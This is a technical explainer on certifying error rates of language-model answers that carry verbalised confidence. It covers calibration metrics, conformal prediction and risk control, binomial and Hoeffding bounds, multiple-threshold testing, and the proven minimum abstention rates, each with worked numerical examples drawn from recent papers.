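# Statistical guarantees for language model answers using stated confidence

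## Stated confidence and what a statistical guarantee is

Stated confidence is the certainty that a language model writes in its text beside an answer; papers usually call it verbalised confidence. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model replies "Canberra. Confidence: 90." People who build question-answering systems would like to accept the answer if that number is high enough, and otherwise abstain or pass the question to a person. This is only useful if they can work out how often the system will accept wrong answers.

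The user can conclude very little from the "90" alone. A single answer is either right or wrong, so the number can be read as a frequency only across a group of answers. If the number is accurate, about 900 of every thousand answers to which the same model gave a 90 will be right. In practice, it is often inaccurate. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the questions where it wrote 100. A guarantee therefore has to come from a record of answers already marked right or wrong, and it has to apply to many questions at once.

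### How a model comes to state a number

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions so that it wrote a level of confidence after each answer ("61%", or "medium"). The model stayed moderately calibrated on kinds of arithmetic it hadn't been trained on. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, prompted chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 for a probability, without fine-tuning. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023; conference paper 2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared prompts and sampling schemes on five models of that period. The figures in these papers describe models that are now several generations old, but researchers still use the papers' prompts and vocabulary.

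Researchers most often ask the model for a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines 0 as almost no chance of being correct, 70 as moderate confidence and 100 as total certainty. A program reads the integer at the end of the reply and divides it by 100. Some researchers ask for the answer and the number together, while others ask for the number in a second step. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for example, shows the model its own full response as a "proposed answer" and asks for a score. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests several scales (0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10) and also replaces the word "probability" with "confidence".

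A model can also choose a phrase, such as "almost certain" or "likely", which must then be converted to a number. Tian and colleagues took the number either from a survey in which 123 people assigned values to such phrases, or from the share of held-out questions the model answered correctly when it used the phrase. The model can also spread its confidence over several candidate answers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a version in which the probabilities must add up to 1 and one option is "none of the above". A reply might give Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and "none of the above" 0.15. For a quantity, the natural form is an interval, such as "the river is between 300 and 340 km long, with 90% confidence". Lin and colleagues pointed out that ordinary language can express a continuous distribution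 in this way, though their experiments used only discrete levels.

These formats are not interchangeable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for confidence as an integer, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlation was 0.126 between the integer and the labels, and −0.069 between the integer and the answer-or-pass choice (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). The largest of these models had seven billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so the figures may not hold for those systems. Still, anyone who picks a threshold with one wording of the prompt has to check it again with another.

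Asking a model for its confidence is useful because many commercial models return only text, without the probability the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Token probabilities also depend on both the claim and its wording. Lin and colleagues observed that a claim with many possible phrasings may have a low probability in each of them. Xiong and colleagues gave the opposite case, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which each word follows naturally from the last. One remedy is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the token "True". This method, called P(True), still requires access to token probabilities.

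Agreement among repeated samples, by contrast, requires only text. If the model answers the same question ten times with some randomness in its sampling, and seven of the ten replies match the answer under test, the agreement score is 0.7. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, but it requires ten answers per question instead of one. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between low-confidence and high-confidence answers. Which signal is better in general remains unsettled. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that disagree, and its own experiments show that which signal does better can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

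### Calibration and ranking power

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of right answers at that confidence. In symbols, P(right | stated confidence = p) = p for every p. For example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

The usual summary of how far a model misses this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

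ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the number of all answers. Suppose a model writes 90 on sixty questions and gets 48 right (80%), and writes 70 on forty others and gets 30 right (75%). The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. (The first gap is overconfidence and the second underconfidence; the absolute value hides that.)

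Ranking power is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Papers report it as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a model gives three right answers at 95, 90 and 70 and one wrong answer at 80, the right answer has the higher confidence in two of the three right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Confidence assigned at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

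A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. A model that always states 80 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero. But because every answer has the same number, its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold accepts either every answer, including the errors, or none. Tian and colleagues made the same point in a footnote, using a system that guesses between two options and always reports 50%. Suppose another model states 60 on each of its 80 right answers and 50 on each of its 20 wrong ones. Its ECE is 0.42, but a threshold of 60 removes every error. This badly calibrated model is much better for deciding which answers to accept. Changing 60 to 100 and 50 to 0 would fix its calibration, while no relabelling could separate the first model's right answers from its wrong ones.

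Real models come close to the useless extreme. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small open models on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of a set of school science questions right, with a fairly low ECE of 0.068 but an AUROC of 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. Ghosh and colleagues saw how this happens. After recalibration, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068) because it clustered near the models' overall accuracy, like the forecasts of someone who predicts the historical average every day.

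### Accepting and refusing answers

The system accepts an answer if the answer's stated confidence is at or above a threshold. The answer rate is the share of questions the system answers at that threshold. Papers often call this rate "coverage", a word that means something different when applied to sets of answers.

Suppose a system receives 100 questions and, at a threshold of 85, answers 80 of them, 8 wrongly. Its answer rate is 80%. Error among answers is the number of mistakes divided by the number of answers given, which is 8/80, or 10%. Most papers call this selective risk, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines it as the expected loss given that the system answers. Joint error divides the same mistakes by all the questions, which gives 8/100, or 8%. It equals the answer rate times the error among answers,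 0.8 × 0.10, so it can never exceed the error among answers. The base error rate is the share of questions the model would get wrong if it answered everything. If that is 20% here, the system withheld 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones.

The gap of two percentage points can grow much larger when the system answers fewer questions. If a higher threshold leaves only 20 answers and all 8 mistakes are still among them, as can happen when a model is most confident where it is wrong, the joint error is still 8%, but 40% of the accepted answers are false. A system that answers nothing has a joint error of zero. Joint error suits an operator who counts total damage over all incoming questions, but a person about to act on an accepted answer needs the error rate among accepted answers.

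Both kinds of error appear in the literature, sometimes in the same paper. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, states the main guarantee for error among answers, but the "effective risk" tracked under changing conditions is a joint error because it scores each abstention as zero. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports both for a self-questioning method on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Averaged over eleven models, the joint error was 4.22 percentage points lower than with ordinary step-by-step answering, but accuracy among the answered questions was only 2.87 points higher. The method abstained on 12.3% of the questions, and the step-by-step baseline had answered only 31.3% of those incorrectly, so most abstentions replaced a correct answer.

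### From a record to a guarantee

The 10% in the example describes 80 past answers. To make a claim about future answers, the operator needs a calibration set, a group of questions held back for choosing the threshold, on which the model's answers have already been checked. Shen used 200 questions for each task. The operator also chooses two numbers in advance. The risk target, alpha, is the highest error rate allowed. The failure probability, delta, is the allowed chance that an unrepresentative calibration set, such as one with unusually easy questions, leads to a threshold that exceeds that rate. With alpha at 0.10 and delta at 0.05, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of accepting a threshold whose true error rate among the answers given is above 10%. If 1,000 hospitals each ran the procedure on their own calibration set, one would expect at most 50 to accept such a threshold. A procedure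 may also find no acceptable threshold, in which case the system answers nothing.

The guarantee depends on a sampling assumption. Questions are exchangeable if shuffling the calibration questions and future ones together would not change their joint probability. If nine calibration questions and one new question are exchangeable, and there are no ties, the new question has exactly a one-in-ten chance of receiving the highest confidence. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas et al., 2024) explains that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one fixed source. Some proofs, including Shen's, do assume independent draws. Calibrating on school science and then answering legal questions violates both assumptions. When the sampling assumption holds, the guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it is valid whatever the questions are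 like and however poor the stated confidence is. Even a model that stated its confidence at random could have a valid guarantee, but it would have no useful threshold unless its base error rate were already low enough.

The best-known guarantees of this kind come from conformal prediction and concern prediction sets. A prediction set is a set of candidate answers, such as Canberra and Sydney, and its coverage is the probability that it contains the right one. Coverage of 90% does not determine how many of the single answers a system accepts are wrong. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction when it groups earlier methods by the error event each controls.

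Three claims about a system are easy to confuse, but we can distinguish them using the 8 mistakes in 80 answers. This time, alpha is 15%.

- **Calibrated on past data.** In some earlier record, answers marked 90 were right about 90% of the time. The claim involves no target and no threshold, and the model that always writes 80 can satisfy its counterpart perfectly.
- **Observed below target.** The system made 10% errors among its answers, and 10% is less than 15%. That is true of those 80 answers, and the next 80 may turn out worse. Kotte found that heuristic rules for abstaining broke the target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, which is not a terrible record, except that an operator has no way of knowing beforehand whether theirs is one of the bad settings.
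- **Proved below target.** Here one needs an upper limit on the true error rate. For a threshold fixed in advance, the exact binomial bound that Shen uses puts that limit at about 17% when delta is 0.05. The system would earn a certificate (a threshold together with a proved bound on error at that threshold) for a target of 20%, and none for 15%. With 80 mistakes in 800 answers the observed rate would be the same and the limit about 12%, low enough for the 15% target.

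In an example from Shen, Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, stated a confidence of 90 in its answer to a legal question about domestic violence. A recalibration fitted on 200 marked questions turned the 90 into 0.696, just under the certified threshold of 0.702, so the system deferred the question to a person. The model's answer was wrong. The certificate behind the threshold had an alpha of 20% and a delta of 0.05, so a user who receives an accepted answer can conclude, with 95% confidence in the calibration, that at most one in five accepted answers is wrong. The certificate covers the accepted answers as a group and gives no separate probability for the user's own question. Campos and colleagues make the same point about prediction sets, whose coverage is a probability over randomly drawn questions.

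## Proofs that hold for any confidence score

A certificate can be valid even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the operator uses the scores only to rank answers. The operator then sets a threshold in that ranking and counts the wrong answers above it, and the guarantee comes from this count. Shen proves that applying a strictly increasing function to the scores leaves every achievable pair of answer rate and error rate unchanged.

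The operator has to fix the model, the prompt, the score and the grading rule before using the calibration set. Kotte, for example, merges several scores into one by logistic regression, and the proof still holds because the regression is fitted to separate data. The grading rule also defines "wrong" in the guarantee. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) by default counts a free-text answer as right if a sentence-similarity model scores it above 0.7 against the reference answer. Its guarantee bounds the share of accepted answers that fail this test, which may differ from the share that are false.

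One invented example will serve for all the constructions below. An operator has 300 multiple-choice questions with known answers, a risk target of 10% and a failure probability of 0.05. The operator will consider twenty thresholds: 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100. The model gets 38 of the 300 wrong, a base error rate of 12.7%, so some abstention is unavoidable under any method. The five strictest thresholds give these counts:

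| Threshold | Answers kept | Wrong | Observed error among answers | Exact 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% |
| 95 | 110 | 5 | 4.5% | 9.3% |
| 90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 85 | 250 | 22 | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| 80 | 280 | 29 | 10.4% | 13.9% |

The last column treats each threshold as if it were the only one under consideration. Its derivation comes with the binomial bound below.

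### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of one answer. The model spreads its confidence over the options, for example Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.08 and Perth 0.02. Give each option a misfit score of 1 minus its stated probability, so that Canberra has 0.40 and Perth 0.98. For each of the 300 calibration questions, take the misfit of the *right* option, and sort these 300 values from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the value at position

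⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈301 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈270.9⌉ = 271,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 271st value is 0.75. For a new question, the prediction set keeps every option with a misfit of at most 0.75, or a stated probability of at least 0.25. Here it keeps Canberra and Sydney.

The proof depends on where the misfit of the new question's right option ranks among the 300 others, from lowest to highest. If the questions are exchangeable and no two values tie, the new value is equally likely to take any of the 301 ranks. The set contains the right option exactly when that rank is 271 or lower, which happens with probability 271/301, or 90.03%. The "+1" in the formula counts the new value. Without it, the operator would take position 270 and get coverage of 89.7%, just short of 90%.

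This argument would still hold if the stated probabilities were random, but the cut-off would be high and the prediction sets would include most of the options. If an operator shows an answer only when the prediction set has one member, the argument does not guarantee 90% accuracy among the answers shown. If half of all questions give such a set, every miss could fall in that half, and one in five of the answers shown would then be wrong despite 90% coverage.

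### Conformal risk control for joint error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the rank argument from coverage to the expected value of any bounded loss that never rises as the rule becomes stricter. Joint error is the expected value of such a loss, which is 1 if the system answers a question wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, control joint error, which they call the "confident-error rate", for a system that takes a vote among sampled lines of reasoning.

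The rule is to take the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 300 questions, this allows 29 wrong answers, since 30/301 is 9.97%. In the example, a threshold of 80 lets through 29 wrong answers. If a threshold of 75 would let through 33, the operator chooses 80, and the system answers 280 of the 300 questions.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Imagine an operator who also knows how the model will do on the next question. This operator picks the lowest threshold with a joint error of at most 10% over all 301 questions.
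2. Given exchangeability, the next question is equally likely to be any one of the 301. At the imagined threshold, the chance that it is an accepted error is therefore at most 10%.
3. The real operator doesn't know the outcome of the next question and counts it as an error, which is where the "+1" in the numerator comes from. The real threshold is therefore never lower than the imagined one.
4. Raising a threshold can turn an accepted wrong answer into an abstention, but it can't create a new accepted error. The expected joint error at the real threshold is therefore also at most 10%.

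Only step 4 requires the loss to be monotone, meaning that it never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Error among answers doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the system accepts ten answers, one of them wrong, and a stricter threshold then removes five of the right ones. The error among answers rises from 10% to 20%. This is an obstacle because the method can fail when the loss isn't monotone. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct such losses for which the method's expected loss is arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

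Angelopoulos and colleagues also offer a repair, which replaces each question's loss at a threshold with its largest value at that threshold or any stricter one. The repaired loss is monotone, so the theorem applies, but they warn that the repair has power only when the original loss is nearly monotone. For error among answers, the repair makes the procedure abstain on every question. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, write the target as an average over all questions, where an accepted wrong answer counts 1 − α, an accepted right answer counts −α, and an abstention counts 0. The error among answers is at most α exactly when this average is at most zero. Every right answer is refused at some stricter threshold, where it counts 0, so the repair raises its value from −α to 0. With no negative values left, the average can't fall below zero,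 and the "+1" correction pushes it above zero at every threshold.

Newer work examines how much of the monotonicity assumption the proof needs. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the argument into two steps. First, monotonicity makes the chosen threshold stable, meaning roughly that leaving out one question can't move it in a harmful direction. Second, stability gives control of the risk. A loss that isn't monotone might still give a stable threshold, and the second step would then still apply.

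### An exact limit on error among answers

For error among answers, a different argument gives a guarantee at any sample size. The operator fixes one threshold, say 90, before looking at any outcomes. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, sort each calibration question as refused, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. If the questions are independent draws from one source, each accepted answer is wrong with the same probability R, independently of the others. R is the true error among answers, which the operator wants to bound. Given 200 accepted answers, the number of wrong ones follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 200 tosses of a biased coin. The stated confidence is used only to decide which answers are accepted.

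The Clopper–Pearson limit, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934, is the largest error rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still have a probability of at least delta. With k errors among n accepted answers, the limit U solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

Statistical software gives U directly as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

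With 12 errors in 200 accepted answers, the threshold passes. If the true error rate were 10%, only 3.2% of calibration sets would have 12 or fewer errors. That is below 5%, so the operator can rule out 10% and everything above it. The probability reaches exactly 5% at the upper limit, U = 9.54%. With 16 errors, the threshold fails, even though the observed rate of 8% is below the target. A true rate of 10% would produce 16 or fewer errors in 20.7% of calibration sets, so the operator can't rule it out, and the limit is 11.90%. Even 13 errors give a limit of 10.14%, so the operator can promise an error rate of at most 10% only if no more than 12 of the 200 accepted answers (6%) are wrong.

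The binomial step needs independent draws, which exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee. Dong and Shinnou state their theorem under exchangeability, but their proof starts by assuming independence. The difference matters if a shared cause makes many answers wrong at once, because the count can then vary much more than a binomial count.

A simpler limit, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds a fixed margin to the observed rate:

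U = k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 12 errors in 200, Hoeffding's limit is 6% + 8.7% = 14.7%, so the threshold fails. This limit is never below the exact one, and it can't certify a target of 10% with fewer than 150 accepted answers, even if all of them are right. Wang and colleagues built versions of COIN on both limits and reported that, on one set of commonsense questions, the Hoeffding version generally retained more of the right answers. For the Vicuna-13B model at a 25% target, the Hoeffding version scored 0.92 and the exact version 0.79. The looser limit never permits a more generous threshold, so the difference must come from their scoring, which set a trial's score to zero whenever the error on the test questions exceeded the target. The exact limit allows error rates closer to the target, so chance variation in the test set pushes them over it more often.

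Other bounds use more information than the average. The empirical Bernstein bound shrinks when the losses vary little. In betting bounds, an imaginary gambler bets that the true error is below the target, and large winnings are evidence that it is. Of 716 combinations of model, task, score and target, Kotte certified 51 with Hoeffding, 72 with Bernstein and 80 with betting at strict targets. However, many of those tasks had graded losses, for which the exact binomial limit isn't available.

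### Paying for the choice of threshold

The argument so far assumes one threshold, fixed in advance. If an operator tries twenty thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, there is a greater risk that it passed by chance. The simplest fix is the union bound, also called the Bonferroni correction, which divides delta by the number of thresholds and computes each limit at the smaller value. With delta = 0.05 and twenty thresholds, the chance that any of the limits is wrong is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, so the guarantee holds for whichever threshold the operator picks.

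This makes it much harder for a threshold to pass. At the 0.0025 level, the upper limit on the error rate for 12 errors in 200 answers rises from 9.54% to 12.3%, and a threshold with 200 accepted answers passes only if at most 8 are wrong. No threshold in the example passes.

Authors differ on which thresholds they count. Dong and Shinnou require a list chosen before anyone sees the calibration outcomes. Shen counts the distinct confidence values in the calibration set, and argues that this is safe because the operator can list them without looking at which answers were right. Dong and Shinnou's theorem doesn't cover their printed algorithm, which computes every limit at delta itself and tries every observed score as a threshold. Anyone implementing their method should therefore follow the theorem.

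*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the problem as multiple hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis for each threshold is that its true error rate is above alpha. The p-value is the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed if the true rate were exactly alpha, which for the threshold of 90 is the 3.2% computed above. Rejecting the null hypothesis certifies the threshold. Any testing method can be used if it keeps the chance of even one false rejection below delta. The operator may then choose any certified threshold, even by looking at the same data again.

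One such method, fixed-sequence testing, often avoids most of the cost of the union bound. The operator fixes an order in advance, normally from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each one at the full delta, and stops at the first failure. In the example the p-values are:

- 0.015 at 100
- 0.031 at 95
- 0.032 at 90
- 0.31 at 85

The first three are below 0.05 and the fourth is not, so the operator certifies 90, and the system answers 200 of the 300 questions. Using the union bound on the same data, the operator could not certify anything.

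Four tests at 5% each still carry a combined risk of at most 5%. The operator can certify an unsafe threshold only by getting past the first unsafe one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the test there comes out correctly, the scan ends and no later mistake can happen. As Kotte states explicitly, the argument doesn't require the error rate to fall steadily as the threshold rises. If the error rate is erratic, however, the scan may stop early and miss safe thresholds later in the sequence.

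A scan that starts at a very strict threshold may stop immediately. Such a threshold may keep only ten answers, and with a target error rate of 10%, it would need to keep at least 29 to pass, even if every answer were right. Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped thresholds with fewer than 25 accepted items in their image classification experiment, and Kotte dropped those with fewer than 20. Wang and colleagues require every stricter threshold to pass as well, and present this as a way around the Bonferroni correction. Read literally, their condition is nearly impossible to meet, because a threshold that keeps a single right answer has an upper limit of 95% on its error rate. In practice, the operator has to start the scan at a less strict threshold, chosen without looking at the outcomes.

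*Learn then Test* also allows several starting points and divides delta among them. With starting points at 100 and 90, p-values would have to be below 0.025. In the example, only the threshold of 100 would then pass, so the system would answer 40 questions instead of 200.

### How many error-free answers a target requires

The smallest calibration set that could ever succeed is one without errors. If the true error rate were alpha, n accepted answers would all be right with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, and the operator can certify alpha once this is no larger than delta. For delta = 0.05:

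| Target for error among answers | One threshold | Union bound over 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57 |
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |

Each entry is the number of accepted answers required, all of them correct. If the system accepts half of the questions, the operator has to mark about 600 to get 299 accepted answers. A single mistake raises the first entry from 29 to 46. The requirement grows in proportion to 1/α, so a target ten times stricter takes about ten times as many answers. Extra thresholds add relatively little to the requirement, which grows only with the logarithm of their number, so twenty thresholds double it.

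These figures show why certificates at 1% are hard to obtain for a language model. The difficulty is mostly in marking the answers. A tighter proof would help very little, because the binomial limit is already exact for a run of error-free answers.

### Average, high-probability and asymptotic promises

"At most 10% errors" can mean three different things, depending on the proof behind it.

The guarantees of split conformal prediction and conformal risk control hold on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The operator has only one of those sets, and it may be a bad one. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each calibrate on 300 questions with conformal risk control, that the base error rate is above 10%, and that no two confidences tie. A binomial calculation shows that the true joint error averages no more than 10% across the hospitals but is above 10% at about 470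 of them. The excess is typically small, because the standard deviation of the joint error across hospitals is about 1.7 percentage points. Gu and colleagues state this limitation of their guarantee.

The binomial certificate's guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, so at most 50 of the 1,000 hospitals would end up with an unsafe threshold. The operator can get the same kind of guarantee for joint error by applying the exact binomial limit to all 300 questions. Because joint error is monotone, the operator doesn't need to correct for trying several thresholds. The allowance then drops from 29 wrong answers to 21, and the threshold of 85 in the example fails because it lets through 22.

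Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested the stronger guarantee on language models that judge which of two summaries people would prefer. They wanted the accepted judgements to agree with people at least 90% of the time, set delta at 0.1, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits with 500 examples each. When they took the lowest threshold with observed disagreement below 10%, GPT-4 met the target on the test data in 47.5% of the splits. With an exact binomial limit and fixed-sequence testing, a cascade of three models met it in 90.8%. The cascade succeeded nearly twice as often while judging only slightly fewer of the comparisons (55.7% against 57.7% for GPT-4 alone), although the two systems also used different models.

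An asymptotic guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. Lin and Dong give this kind of guarantee for error among accepted answers. At each threshold, they compute the average described earlier (1 − α for an accepted wrong answer, −α for a right one). They accept a threshold if its average, and that of every stricter threshold, is below zero by a small margin that vanishes as the sample grows. This smooths the curve of averages instead of each question's loss, so the −α from right answers still counts. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that smoothing the average gives a lower risk curve than smoothing every loss, but the threshold loses the finite-sample correction behind the stronger theorem.

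With a target of 15%, Lin and Dong observed average error rates of 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical ones. The system's acceptance rates were about six and seven percentage points higher, respectively, than with a Hoeffding limit. The average error rates give little information about how often a single calibration exceeded the target. The gain in acceptance would be smaller against the exact binomial limit, which accepts at least as many answers as Hoeffding's.

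The procedures part ways on the same 300 questions:

| Quantity and promise | Threshold chosen | Answers kept | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint error, on average | 80 | 280 | 29 |
| Joint error, with 95% probability | 90 | 200 | 12 |
| Error among answers, asymptotic | 85 | 250 | 22 |
| Error among answers, with 95% probability, fixed sequence | 90 | 200 | 12 |
| Error among answers, with 95% probability, union bound over 20 | none | 0 | 0 |

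"Risk controlled at 10%" on a product sheet could refer to any of these rows. At the threshold of 80, more than 10% of the accepted calibration answers were wrong, yet the method's guarantee still holds.

### What ties do

Language models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so many answers share the same stated confidence. All the guarantees above still hold if the operator handles these ties correctly, but the ties make them coarser.

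In split conformal prediction, suppose that the right option had a stated probability of exactly 0.25 on 60 calibration questions, which occupy positions 230 to 289 when the questions are sorted by score. The cutoff, at position 271, falls among these ties, so the prediction set must keep every option at 0.25. Coverage rises to about 96%, and if a model gives each of four options 0.25, the set contains all four. If confidence varied continuously, there would be no ties, and the miss rate would lie within 1/(n + 1) of the target, where n is the number of calibration questions. Adding a tiny random number to each score restores this guarantee, but two identical replies can then lead to different sets.

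With conformal risk control, tied wrong answers are accepted or rejected together. If 5 wrong answers have a confidence above 90 and another 35 have exactly 90, lowering the threshold to include 90 raises the number of accepted errors from 5 to 40, when only 29 are allowed. The operator has to set the threshold above 90, which gives a joint error of around 2% but rejects many right answers. The formula can also give a threshold that fails, because it takes the lower edge of all passing thresholds. Here every value above 90 passes, so the edge is 90 itself, and a system that accepts answers "at or above 90" would accept all 35 tied errors. Gu and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting only answers strictly above the threshold. Choosing from a fixed list of thresholds, as in the example, also avoids it.

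Ties help the binomial certificate slightly. If the model uses only six distinct confidence values, Shen's version of the union bound divides delta by six instead of twenty. But the operator must still accept or refuse each tied group as a whole. Splitting a group at random wouldn't help much, since the answers kept would have the same expected error rate as those refused.

Recalibration can create new ties. Isotonic regression, which maps stated confidence to accuracy with a step function that never decreases, reduced the number of distinct values from an average of 20.2 to 5.3 in Shen's experiments. Which values it merges also depends on which answers were right, so an operator who fits the function and certifies a threshold on the same questions loses the guarantee. Shen used Platt scaling, which fits a smooth rising curve and keeps every value distinct.

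## Proofs of what no procedure can promise

A system can have a valid certificate and still refuse every question. Some refusals result from weak proofs or small calibration sets, but others are unavoidable. Several theorems set a minimum on how much a system must refuse, and they rule out some guarantees altogether.

### The minimum share of refusals

Kotte proves that if a model's base error rate μ is above the target α, any system that keeps the error rate among its answers at or below α must leave at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions unanswered.

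1. The accepted wrong answers make up at most αp of all questions.
2. The refused wrong answers make up at most 1 − p of all questions, which happens if every refused answer was wrong.
3. The two together are μ, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The proof assumes nothing about the score, so the minimum refusal rate is the same whether a system uses stated confidence, inspects the model's internals, or can identify every wrong answer. With μ at 22% and α at 10%, that minimum is 0.12/0.90, or 13.3%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 220 wrong. If the system refuses 134 of those, it makes 86 errors in 866 answers, or 9.9%. If it refuses only 133, the error rate is just over 10%. For joint error, the minimum is slightly lower, μ − α or 12%, because each refusal removes at most one error and the denominator stays at 1,000.

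A cruder formula, 1 − α/μ, gives 54.5% here, the share an operator would have to refuse *at random* to bring joint error down to 10%. Kotte compared both formulas with an imaginary rule with access to every right answer, in 159 combinations of model, dataset and target. The rule never refused less than the floor, as the theorem requires, and it refused less than the cruder formula's share in 156 of them.

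Real systems refuse far more than the floor. In Kotte's experiments, Qwen2.5-14B had a base error rate of 22% on humanities exam questions, so its floor for a 10% error target was 13.3% of questions refused. No threshold passed, so the system refused everything. Kotte splits the smallest achievable share of refusals into the floor and two gaps.

The *dispersion gap* is the difference between the floor and the share of outputs that a perfect ranking must refuse. It arises when answers can be partly wrong, because the floor is calculated as if each refusal could remove a complete error. A system that extracts names from a document, for example, may make many half-errors and few complete ones. In Kotte's example, losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 50%, and the target is 25%. The floor is 33.3%, but even a perfect ranking has to refuse half of the outputs, so the gap is 16.7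 percentage points. The gap is always zero if every answer is either completely right or completely wrong.

The *ordering gap* arises when some wrong answers have higher confidence than some right ones. In the example with 300 calibration questions, the model got 38 wrong, and the floor is nine refusals. If the observed error rates were the true ones, the loosest threshold on the list that meets the 10% target would be 85, which refuses 50 questions. The 41 refusals above the floor come from the imperfect ranking and from having only twenty thresholds on the list. The certified threshold of 90 refuses 100 questions. The additional 50 refusals come from having to prove the error rate from a small sample. Kotte's split leaves them out because it takes the true error rates as known.

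More calibration data would reduce only those last 50 refusals. The floor falls only if the model makes fewer mistakes. On the same humanities questions, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a base error rate of 35% and a floor of 27.8%, while the 72-billion version had an error rate of 17% and a floor of 7.8%. An operator can estimate the base error rate μ before calibrating, though the estimate needs its own margin for sampling error. If the model gets 220 of 1,000 sampled questions wrong, Kotte's correction (with delta at 0.1) lowers the floor the operator can claim from 13.3% to about 9%.

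### No useful promise for a single question

A user who reads "I am 90% sure of this answer" will take the 90% as a claim about their own question, but a certificate covers only the accepted answers as a group. A distribution-free procedure must refuse nearly every question to make the stronger promise that, with 95% confidence in the calibration, *every* question it accepts has at most a 10% chance of a wrong answer.

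The proof assumes that questions are so varied that any exact question has almost no chance of coming up twice, which is realistic for free text.

1. Pick any group that makes up one question in 10,000. The calibration set contains no question from this group with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97%.
2. Imagine a second world with the same questions, the same answers and the same stated confidences, except that the model's answers to this group are all wrong. A distribution-free promise has to hold in that world too, so the system can accept questions from the group in at most 5% of calibrations.
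3. If the calibration set misses the group, the operator has no way to tell the two worlds apart, and the system behaves the same in both. In the original world, it therefore accepts questions from the group in at most 5% + 3% = 8% of calibrations.
4. This is true of any group that small. Divide all questions into 10,000 such groups, and the average answer rate can't exceed 8%.

A larger calibration set doesn't help, because the same argument applies to smaller groups. With 300,000 calibration questions, a group that makes up one in ten million questions gives the same 8%, and still smaller groups bring the limit down to 5%. An operator could reach 5% without looking at any data, by accepting every answer in a random 5% of calibrations and none in the rest.

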